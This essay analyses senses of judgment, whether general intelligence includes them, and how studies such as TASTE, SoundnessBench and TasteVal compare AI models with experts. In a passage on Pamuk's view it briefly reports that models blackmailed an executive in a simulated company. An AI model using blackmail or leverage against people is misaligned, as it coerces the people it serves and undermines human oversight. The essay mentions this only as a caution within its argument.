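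Practical wisdom, unlike Kant's power of judgment, includes having good aims. Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim you choose. A poisoner who plans well is clever but lacks practical wisdom. *A phronetic approach to healthcare*, from the think tank FreedomLab, applies the idea to doctors. It divides their work into diagnosing the symptoms, analyzing the patient's condition, identifying possible treatments and choosing one. Even a perfect diagnosis can leave the choice of treatment open.

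### Weighing ends

Suppose everyone now agrees about the facts. If the surgeon operates, there is a 70% chance that the man goes home with the aneurysm repaired, a 22% chance that he survives but needs full-time care, and an 8% chance that he dies. If she doesn't, he goes home with an aneurysm that may burst. These figures don't settle whether she should operate.

Three economists use "judgment" as the name for what is missing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard theory of decisions, in which you choose the action *x* with the highest expected payoff:

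expected payoff of *x* = Σ P(*θ*) × *u*(*x*, *θ*)

Here *θ* (theta) is a possible state of the world, P(*θ*) is its probability, and *u*(*x*, *θ*) is how good or bad doing *x* would be in that state. Prediction supplies the probabilities, while judgment means finding out *u*, which takes time and effort. Prat (2019) points out in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* that almost all economists and computer scientists make the very unrealistic assumption that the decision maker already knows *u*.

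The same probabilities can lead to opposite choices. Two hypothetical patients, Joe and Sam, each have an aneurysm, with identical scans and odds. Joe wants to live as long as possible. Sam has lived alone for thirty years and dreads depending on anyone. They rate the outcomes from 0 to 100, and the rating for leaving the aneurysm untreated already allows for the chance that it bursts.

| | Probability | Joe | Sam |
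|---|---|---|---|
| Operate: home, aneurysm repaired | 0.70 | 100 | 100 |
| Operate: full-time care | 0.22 | 70 | 10 |
| Operate: death | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of operating | | 85.4 | 72.2 |
| Value of leaving it alone | | 75 | 75 |

Joe should have the operation and Sam shouldn't, though they differ only in how they rate life in full-time care. With these odds, operating is the better choice for anyone who rates it above about 23.

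In the economists' basic model, forecasts are worthless without judgment. The decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff *S* and a risky one that pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. Before using judgment, she knows only that the risky action has a chance *v* of paying *R* in any given state. Its expected payoff is therefore *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in every state, regardless of how likely each state is. If *R* is 100, *r* is 0, *S* is 75 and *v* is one half, the risky action has an expected payoff of 50, so she will choose the safe one however good the forecast is. A forecast becomes useful once she knows in which states the risky action pays *R*. The economists find that, as long as judgment isn't too difficult, prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the other more valuable.

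Some of what the economists count as judgment looks like more prediction, though. Their main example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that might be fraudulent. The bank needs to know what it loses by refusing an honest customer, but that depends largely on how many such customers leave, which the bank could study. The economists define prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes forecasting how many customers will leave. Prat's example of university admissions has the same problem. An algorithm can predict applicants' grades, but the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades serves its long-term goals. Whether those people will have successful careers is also a prediction. Whether the university should care more about successful graduates or ethical ones is a different kind of question, because no amount of data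 about graduates could settle it.

The same is true of Sam's 10. He may be wrong about how he would feel after a year in care, since people often adapt to things they dreaded, and a good forecast could correct him. He would still have to decide how much his present dread should count against contentment he might feel later, which a forecast can't settle and which is what "weighing ends" means here.

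The economists' 2019 model assumes that only people can exercise judgment, so it can't be evidence for that claim. In an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Euchner and Agrawal (2025) repeat that only people can weigh values, preferences and tradeoffs.

### Answerable commitment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks judgment requires more than the abilities described so far. A medical student could show all of them in an exam. She could estimate the risk, decide that an imaginary patient isn't fit, and weigh the outcomes by the preferences given in the question. If she got it wrong, nobody would die, and she wouldn't have to explain herself to the patient's daughter.

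In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith contrasts two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculating kind, at which computers excel. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), who knew Smith for thirty years, explains that by "dispassionate" he meant fair, unbiased and open-minded. She says he combined this with caring about the world, and spoke of a "dispassionate passion".

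Smith's central idea is that someone who judges holds their representations accountable to the world. A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a chart, a scan or a belief. Holding it accountable means treating it as being about something that exists independently of it and can show it to be wrong. When the two disagree, the person must revise or abandon the representation, which Smith calls deferring to the world.

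His example, which Keer quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, is a computer that copies a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it can't distinguish the stick you meant from whichever stick is in the drive. A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose the schedule lists the patient in bed 4 for surgery at nine, and overnight a nurse moves him to bed 6. A system that works only from the schedule will send for the wrong man. The surgeon means to operate on that particular patient, whichever bed he is in, and if she finds a stranger on the table, she knows the error is in the schedule.

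A hospital can deal with this swap by scanning wristbands, though Smith could answer that a wristband is only another description, which someone could also swap. A system that kept looking for such mismatches and correcting itself would still do a good part of what he asks, and other people could test how well it did so. But he also writes that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it", which is harder to test. He wants systems that "go to bat for the truth", a phrase Wilson quotes in a review, *The promise of artificial intelligence* (2019). A surgeon who notices that the chart doesn't match her patient, but carries on because the operating room is booked, has detected the error without caring enough about it.

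The commitment is also to other people. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, argues that you need some stake in an outcome to be ethically and legally accountable for a decision about it. A surgeon, for example, has her reputation, conscience, and license at stake. The account in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) likewise includes being answerable both for getting things right and to other people, who may challenge how you framed a problem.

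Smith compared judgment to Aristotle's *phronesis*, and *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) also traces the requirement to care about the truth to Aristotle. Like *phronesis*, judgment is an ideal, and Mitchell quotes Smith as calling it the standard to which human thinking should aspire. A tired surgeon who approves an operation from the chart alone is only reckoning. Hauser wishes Smith had written more about people who lack judgment, such as those whose prejudices distort how they see others. Keer finds it hard to tell where Smith is describing a specific mechanism and where he is only sketching what a future theory should explain. The complaint is reasonable because Smith's account combines at least three requirements: correcting representations against the world, caring whether they are right, and taking responsibility. A person or system might meet one without the others, and whether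 a machine could meet them all is a separate question.

### Failing in one sense only

The surgeon could do well in three of the four senses and badly in the other.

| Sense | What she has to settle | How she could fail at this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | How likely the man is to die or to need full-time care | She puts the risk of death at 18% when it is 8% |
| Application | Whether "fit for surgery" describes him | She counts him as fit because he got to the top of the stairs |
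| Weighing ends | Whether more years are worth the risk of dependence | She assumes that he wants to live as long as possible |
| Answerable commitment | Whether she will check the chart against the man and answer for the result | She decides correctly from the chart, never looks at him, and is ready to blame the guideline |

Different things help with each failure. A few colleagues could correct a wild estimate, but no number of colleagues could tell the man how much he should mind living in care. Practice with real patients improves a surgeon's sense of who is fit, but it may not make her care more about them and could even make her less careful.

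*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) conflates two of the senses when it describes human judgments as both guided by personal values and shaped by real consequences for the person judging. The two often go together in people, but an adviser who has no stake in the outcome can still weigh a patient's values well, and having a lot at stake doesn't prevent a surgeon from getting them wrong.

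### Taste and discernment

"Taste" commonly means either what a person likes or a sense of what is beautiful. Kahneman keeps personal likes separate from judgment because variation in them is often welcome, as it is among film reviewers. Kant, in a later book, considered taste in beauty a kind of judgment. He argued that someone who calls a painting beautiful expects others to agree, though no rule could prove it to them.

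The other meaning of judgment is a sense of what is worth working on, which scientists and designers call taste when they praise it in a colleague. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes this as expert judgment of which problems are worth posing and which moves are promising. It combines estimation of whether a problem will probably lead somewhere with weighing ends, to decide whether the result would be worth having. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish a similar ability, "opportunity judgment", from the judgment in their earlier model, which they now call "payoff judgment". Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given state, and opportunity judgment is recognizing a chance to start or improve something. A surgeon with only payoff judgment chooses well between operating and waiting, while one with opportunity judgment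 may think of sending the patient for six weeks of physiotherapy first, to see whether he becomes fit enough for the operation.

Discernment is the ability to tell apart things that look alike. An essay from the business school ESCP describes it as separating performance from reality, and illustrates it with a 1950s television show in which three people claimed to be the same person and a panel had to pick out the real one. Discernment contributes to estimation and application, because you can't assess a case well if you have mistaken what kind of case it is. It is also close to what Smith asks for, since it depends on remembering that appearances can be wrong. When the surgeon asks the man whether he wants the operation, the man looks at his daughter before saying yes. A discerning surgeon would ask him again after his daughter had left the room.

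## Whether general intelligence includes judgment

The surgeon who waits for the daughter to leave before asking again is using information, a glance, to reach an objective, which is to find out what the man wants. Described like that, her judgment is intelligence applied to a hard case, and a sufficiently intelligent machine should have it too. The argument for including judgment in general intelligence goes like this:

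1. To judge a case is to use information about it so as to reach an objective.
2. General intelligence is competence at using information in that way over a wide range of tasks, including new ones.
3. A system with human-level general intelligence is therefore at least as competent at judging as people are.
4. So it judges as well as people do.

If this inclusion argument works, nobody has to build judgment into AI separately, because enough general intelligence will bring it along.

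Step 1 clearly holds for estimation. The surgeon uses the scan and the man's age to estimate his risk of dying, and her objective is to be accurate. It also holds for application, though the objective is less obvious. The guideline includes the words "fit for surgery" so that surgeons operate on people who are likely to survive. Counting this man as fit because he got to the top of the stairs defeats that purpose.

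Weighing ends is harder to fit in. The surgeon can be right or wrong about how Sam feels about living in care, but when Sam decides how much his present dread should count, he is partly settling what his objective is. Clarifying a vague aim would still fit step 1, but Sam presumably cares about some things for their own sake, and step 1 doesn't cover deciding what those are. Answerable commitment fits worst, because being the person the family can hold responsible isn't a use of information.

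Step 2 supports the argument because a case that no available rule settles is new in some respect. A system that handled only cases its rules already settled would therefore lack general intelligence, however many rules it had.

Step 3 depends on what "human-level" means. If it means a high average over many tasks, step 3 doesn't follow, because a system could be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging cases, just as a student with an average of 80% may have got 40% in history. If it means at least as good as people at essentially all tasks, step 3 follows, because judging cases is one of those tasks. But then we would have to test a system's judgment before we could know that it had human-level general intelligence, so the argument can't replace the test.

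Research on people gives a reason to doubt the inference in Step 4 from what a system can do to what it does.

### Clever people who judge badly

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. One was the framing effect, where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Another was myside bias, where people evaluate evidence in a way that favors their existing views or their own group.

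Researchers testing for myside bias told one group of university students in the United States that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban the Explorer. Students above the median in cognitive ability showed as much bias as those below it.

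No student saw both versions (a between-subjects design), so nothing warned the students to set their loyalties aside. When there is a warning, students with higher ability do better. For example, when told to assume that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes, they are better at ignoring what they know and concluding that cigarettes are healthy. Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps people override a first reaction once they realize they need to, but does much less to help them realize it.

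In a later summary, *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) put the correlation between intelligence and performance on various probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, which means intelligence explains about 4% to 12% of the variation. In one of their examples, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a false positive for 5% of uninfected people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely is she to be infected? The most common answer is 95%, and doctors get this wrong too. The right answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%, because for every 1,000 people, the test catches the one who is infected and wrongly flags about 50 others.

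Cleverer people may even be more partisan. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility toward political opponents and more favoritism toward their own side.

### How far apart they really are

Some psychologists think intelligence and rational thinking are much closer than this. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes Timothy Bates's study of 1,570 twins. The twins took ability tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A single factor explained both sets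 of scores, and Bates concluded that the puzzles are "a great little IQ test". This challenges the view of Stanovich and West, who use the same puzzle to illustrate what intelligence tests miss. But a few arithmetic puzzles don't measure whether someone is fair to the other side in an argument.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested a broader sample of 331 adults, about half of whom had never been to college. This matters because students at one university differ less in ability than the general public, which tends to shrink any correlation. After allowing for measurement error, general intelligence and rational thinking correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variation. That is a good deal more than Stanovich and West's figures suggest, but it still leaves plenty of room for intelligent people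 to reason badly. However, Burgoyne and colleagues dropped one of their four rationality tests because people who did better on the other tests tended to do worse on it, and the remaining three mostly measured reasoning about probability.

*Overemphasized "g"* (2017) argues that tests of bias should be reliable and correlate highly with one another before anyone treats rationality as separate from intelligence. Many don't meet that standard yet. The rationality tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used had reliabilities of 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 for their tests of cognitive ability, where 1 would mean no random error. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed measures of 41 biases from 108 studies and concluded that some biases still lack a reliable measure. A noisy test correlates weakly with everything, so some of the low correlations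 may be due more to the tests than to the people who took them. This problem affects the car study less because it compares groups and doesn't need a bias score for each person.

FORRT's *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2008 work and marks it as failed. According to the project's data on R-universe, a site for statistical software, the attempt repeated only the eighth study, in which ability *did* help. In the original study, students who answered correctly had SAT scores about half a standard deviation higher than those who didn't. In the replication, which was smaller and rated by the project as somewhat lower in quality, the gap was 0.15 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. The failed replication therefore doesn't count against the finding that cleverer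 students were just as biased.

All this evidence concerns intelligence as IQ tests measure it. Stanovich and West define rational thinking as acting appropriately given your goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. This is very close to intelligence under the three-part definition, so their findings don't show that judgment lies outside intelligence in that sense. They show that a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of good judgment, even in people. It may be even weaker evidence in machines, which can have one ability without others that accompany it in people.

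The findings also show a gap in step 4. The students who were lenient toward the Ford could probably have been more even-handed if someone had told them to try. Burgoyne and colleagues quote another psychologist's distinction between "what people are able to do and what they are inclined to do". If intelligence is a capacity, then a system could have all the competence described in step 3 and still judge badly until someone reminded it to use that competence. The inclusion argument therefore needs the further premise that the system uses its competence unprompted when a case calls for it.

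### Ten faculties, none of them judgment

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for machines. Its Google DeepMind framework divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. None is called judgment, although Binet thought judgment was the fundamental faculty.

Judgment could still be there under other names. Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and ability to monitor and control it, would help the surgeon realize how unsure she is of her 8%. Executive functions include planning and inhibition, and inhibition would stop her from accepting the first answer that came to mind. Problem solving covers finding an effective treatment, and social cognition covers noticing the man's glance at his daughter and responding to it properly. Together with reasoning and memory, these four abilities seem to cover estimation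 and application quite well.

A person might have each of these faculties and still fail to combine them. A surgeon might know that she is unsure and see that the man is under pressure, yet never connect the two and wonder whether she has misunderstood what he wants. Burnell and colleagues recognize the general problem and treat problem solving and social cognition as composite faculties, which depend on using several others together. Judgment may be best understood as another composite faculty.

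Weighing ends fits the ten faculties less well, because the surgeon could use social cognition to learn what Sam cares about but not to decide how much weight it deserves. Burnell and colleagues class willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as "propensities", which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They consider propensities very important but leave a full account to other work. On this scheme, good judgment in the ordinary sense is partly ability and partly propensity, so a system could do well on all ten faculties and still take risks that a sensible surgeon would not.

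### Having a stake in the world

Smith would reject the inclusion argument at step 1, because using information to reach an objective sounds like what he calls reckoning. He wrote that no approach to AI, past, present or on the horizon, had begun to deal with what constructing judgment would involve, in a passage from his 2019 book that Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. In another, he argued that computers represent the world in ways that matter to us, but nothing matters to them: "They don't give a damn". Mitchell thinks this is still true in 2026. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith claimed that nobody had a plan for giving judgment to a machine, not that only human beings could ever have it.

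He can't have been asking for a stake alone, since the students in the car study arguably had one. They were fonder of their own country's cars, which made their judgment worse. He meant dispassionate caring, and he also wanted anyone who judges to be able to tell what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk replied in 2023 that this standard is highly idealized and very demanding, even for people. Smith admitted that people often fall short of it. He also thought that we should use AI without judgment only if we are prepared to take responsibility for every step of its reasoning and every piece of data it uses. Pamuk objects that this doesn't follow. People have the capacity for judgment, but to decide whether a person should keep control of a decision, we also need to know how often people exercise that capacity well, what happens when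 they don't, and whether the results are worse than when a machine gets it wrong. She thinks we might sometimes be better off without the person.

She also doubts that everyone should accept Smith's standard. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is whichever one produces the most well-being, needs good data and a lot of calculation, and a machine might be better at both. Standards have also changed before. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people saw feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but once machines could calculate, it became common to dismiss calculation as mindless.

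Pamuk seems right about when to use AI. A hospital that wants to avoid operating on the wrong man should compare how often its surgeons and the AI system make that mistake, and how often each catches it in time. Her argument assumes that AI isn't manipulative or self-interested, though she adds "for now". That assumption needs checking for each system, since models have blackmailed an executive in a simulated company.

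Smith could accept all this and still be right about judgment at its best. But the inclusion argument compares machines with people, who are often tired or in a hurry. A system that cared about nothing might match a surgeon who approves an operation from the chart alone, though it would be harder to match one who stops because something about the patient looks wrong. If Smith is right that noticing such things depends on caring, systems that don't care should keep missing them, however good they are at calculation. That prediction can be tested. If they stop missing them, what remains of his claim will be about the nature of judgment rather than how well machines perform.

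### Ability and authority

Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, instead separates decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgment. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, and you would want a machine to answer it if the machine were demonstrably better at doing so. There is "no factual answer" to what a country's immigration policy should be, or to whether your right to play music outweighs your neighbor's right to quiet. He thinks people will probably continue to make these value judgments.

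It is not obvious that ability is a reason for people, rather than machines, to decide questions that have no right answer. If there is no right answer, people can't be better at finding it. Some answers are still worse than others, for example because they rest on false beliefs about what immigrants do or overlook the neighbor who works nights. But avoiding such mistakes takes knowledge and careful reasoning, and a machine could be better at that than a town council.

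Schneier's conclusion makes more sense as a claim about who has the authority to decide. Suppose a visiting professor understands a town's quarrel about noise better than anyone who lives there. She may give the council excellent advice, but she doesn't get a vote, for reasons unrelated to her intelligence. Similarly, a surgeon who has known Sam for years may predict his choices more accurately than he can, but she still needs his consent. If conflicts of value have no factual answer, it matters even more that the people who must live with a decision help make it.

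Whether a machine could weigh ends well is a separate question from whether its answer should be final. Schneier gives no reason to think a machine couldn't weigh them well. But people could reasonably refuse to let its answer be final even if it were wiser than they are. They could also delegate some decisions to it, as they already do to judges and arbitrators, which would give it authority without making it more intelligent.

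Schneier suggests that people work out the rules and machines apply them, sending the hard cases back. To pick out the hard cases, a machine has to recognize when a rule doesn't quite fit, which is judgment in the sense of application. A machine without it would return either far too many cases or the wrong ones. His proposal therefore keeps the authority with people but depends on machines having a good deal of judgment.

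### What more information would cure

According to *Heavy is the Head*, an essay by the head of a company's people analytics team, people who say that AI lacks judgment usually mean that it lacks the relevant context, doesn't reason the way a brain does, or isn't accountable for its decisions.

More information would fix a lack of context. Much of what we call judgment in a manager with 25 years' experience is having seen many situations before, such as reorganizations that went wrong, and AI can supply many of those patterns in seconds. It is more likely to miss a long pause in a meeting that means nobody really agrees. Neither an AI system nor a brilliant person could know about the pause from the minutes alone. This is ignorance rather than poor judgment, and letting the system hear the meeting would fix it. The essay predicts that this problem will be solved soon.

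A system can misread information it already has, and the failure can look like missing context. For example, if it detects a pause in a meeting and interprets it as agreement, more recordings of that meeting wouldn't help, though better training might. So before deciding that a system lacks judgment, it is worth giving it everything a person in the same position would know and seeing whether it still makes the mistake.

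*Heavy is the Head* also argues that people learn judgment partly through their bodies, for example from the lurch in the stomach when they discover an error after the decision has gone out. The essay allows that a machine might develop something that works similarly by another route. The different route would matter to someone studying brains, but probably not to someone relying on the machine's decisions.

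No amount of data would make an AI system accountable. When a driverless car kills someone, we want a person to answer for it, even if such cars are much safer than human drivers. The essay traces this wish back to Roman law, under which a judge who gave a corrupt or biased verdict had to compensate the person it harmed. Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily help, because someone who approves decisions without the time or information to challenge them isn't really accountable for them, though they may get the blame.

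Accountability serves two purposes, and AI may need it for only one of them. It gives people a reason to be careful, because they don't want to lose their license or lie awake over a mistake. A machine that was equally careful without that pressure wouldn't need it. But accountability also lets the person who was harmed demand an explanation from someone who can make amends, and careful work doesn't provide that. The law could provide it by making the company that runs the system liable, though the company would then answer for the decision instead of the system.

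### Which kinds of judgment come with general intelligence

If "human-level" general intelligence means matching people at essentially all tasks, then a system that has it must be able to estimate and apply rules to cases as well as people do. People routinely do both, using information to reach answers that can be right or wrong. If "human-level" means only a high average across tasks, the system would probably match people at both, but it might not.

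Such a system would probably also use these abilities without a reminder. Nobody will be there to warn it during most of a long, unfamiliar assignment, so a system that never questioned its first impressions would fail too often to count as generally intelligent. But this is not guaranteed, since people are generally intelligent and still have large blind spots.

General intelligence also includes the ability to work out what someone else values and to notice when those values conflict, because people do this for one another all the time. It doesn't necessarily include giving those values the weight a decent person would. A system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing probably knows how decent people weigh things, which makes it easier to train the system to do the same. But if the orthogonality thesis is even roughly right, knowing this doesn't guarantee that the system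 will act on it. If reason can show that some ends are better than others, as Müller and Cannon suspect, then a very intelligent system would be more likely to have good ends, though still not certain to.

The parts of answerable commitment need to be considered separately. Checking a chart against the patient is an ability, and general intelligence makes it likely, since a system that never corrected its picture of the world would do badly at anything new. Caring about the result doesn't follow from the definition, which doesn't mention experience or concern. Being answerable and having the authority to decide depend on a system's position among people. A surgeon who has just retired can estimate a patient's risk as well as before, but she no longer has the right to operate.

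## What would show that AI matches human judgment

A hospital could test in several ways whether an AI system judges patients as well as the retired surgeon. It could check how often the system agrees with other surgeons, or follow the patients to see whether the system's or the retired surgeon's estimates were more accurate. It could give the system a long assignment and assess the results after six months. It could also examine whether the system reaches its answers the way a good surgeon does. AI has done well by some of these criteria and badly by others.

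### Agreement with experts

Agreement is the easiest criterion to apply because it requires only experts' opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

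The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and that preference counts as the right answer. Researchers from outside that person's discussion agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. No other model scored clearly above chance, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near it, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

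Part of the gap seems to come from models misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question right, while random guessing would get about half right.

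The researchers also had an advantage because they could discuss the proposals, while the models had nobody to discuss them with. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgments that someone had discussed and still felt sure about. So the test shows that models trail researchers who have discussed a case and have a strong opinion, but not that they trail a researcher working alone on an ordinary pair of proposals.

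In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with a different kind of expert opinion, the soundness scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They took 1,099 research plans from these papers, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74% of the plans that reviewers had considered unsound. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but they also rejected most of the good ones.

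| Instructions | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 59% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58% |

Random answers would average 50% in the last column. The strict instructions made the models reject plans more often, but on the whole didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models under the standard instructions, but under the strict ones it approved none of the sound plans.

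The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some plans down for problems that appeared only in the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same information the models had. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound, so missing information explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. The models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may approve fewer unsound plans.

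### A perfect judge would disagree with the experts

Agreement has a flaw that better experiments can't remove. Suppose two experts agree on 77% of yes-or-no cases, and that they make mistakes equally often and independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *p*,

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

and *p* is about 0.87. A judge who was never wrong would disagree with an expert whenever the expert was wrong, and so would agree with either of them only 87% of the time.

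| How often a judge is right | How often it agrees with one of the experts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 60% |
| 87% (as good as the experts) | 77% |
| 100% | 87% |

If TASTE met these assumptions, Fable 5 would be right about 64% of the time and the researchers about 87%. A model that agreed with an expert 95% of the time would have to copy some of the expert's mistakes.

Real experts' mistakes are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. Two surgeons who trained under the same teacher might agree about every patient and both be wrong about a fifth of them. If each were scored by agreement with the other, both would get 100%. A perfect judge scored against either surgeon would get 80% and look like the least competent of the three.

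When an AI and human experts disagree, it can be hard to say which is mistaken. In one experiment, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in an imaginary war-crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. In 2025 the law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the previous year. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in the original experiment. Prompts designed to make it behave more like the judges didn't work.

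GPT-4o failed if the standard is agreement with experienced judges. But an unsympathetic defendant with precedent on his side would do better to have the model hear his appeal. The judges may have been showing mercy where the rule was too harsh, or they may have just favored people they liked. Deciding between these requires a view of what judges ought to do, which we can't get by counting how often the model agrees with them.

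Some experts are also better standards than others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein on when to trust an expert's intuition. The field must be regular enough to have learnable patterns, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. A surgeon who sees many similar patients and finds out what happens to them meets both conditions. Someone who has worked in AI safety for two years may not, because it can take much longer to find out whether a project was a good idea.

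Experts agree more when they work from explicit standards. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed experts about how they evaluate AI answers to questions about the news, turned their reasoning into written standards, and built an automated judge that applies them. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether an answer was politically neutral, where 1 would be perfect. This is useful, but a case requires less judgment the more completely the standards settle it.

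### What happened afterward

The alternative to asking experts is to wait for the outcome. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for research by setting eight machine-learning problems, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model, and measuring how quickly people and models made progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn's design separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The participant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the participant then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor and last up to 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to study the relevant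 literature beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain result and a model reached it in 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and a model's results vary enormously between them, but all of it is above 1. A run by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

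People were still better at some parts of the work. The best of them first measured how much the results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. It found no entirely new component in any of them, and the experts' solutions had none either.

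### Why TASTE and TasteVal disagree

The same models did well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE, so newer models don't explain the difference in results. Claude Opus 4.8 was near chance on TASTE and reached 0.84 of the expert baseline on TasteVal. Opus 5 was also near chance on TASTE, but it scored 1.12 on four of TasteVal's problems, about level with the experts.

Feedback is a more likely explanation. In TasteVal, participants work on a problem already chosen for them. After each experiment they get a reliable score, usually within minutes, and can try something else. In TASTE, a model reads two plans once and picks one. It also has to decide which problem matters more, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn left the choice of problem out of their test.

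Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of the feedback from four problems, so that participants never learned how their work would be scored, and Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, this could be chance, and experts might have done worse too, since none tried the harder version. If the drop is real, part of the models' advantage comes from trying things and seeing what works, which a surgeon deciding whether to operate on one man cannot do.

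The other possibility is that the TASTE researchers were wrong. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the researchers' preferences are untested predictions. Running both projects in even twenty of the pairs would be expensive, but it would give some idea of whether the models' preferences or the researchers' were better. Until someone does this, there is good evidence that AI matches experts at making progress on a measurable problem, but little evidence either way on whether it matches them at choosing which problems to work on.

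### Forecasting

Forecasting is probably the best test of estimation, since nobody can look up the answer in advance and the outcome eventually shows who was right. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If you say 80%, your error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions, the people with the lowest average error are those who are confident mostly when they turn out to be right.

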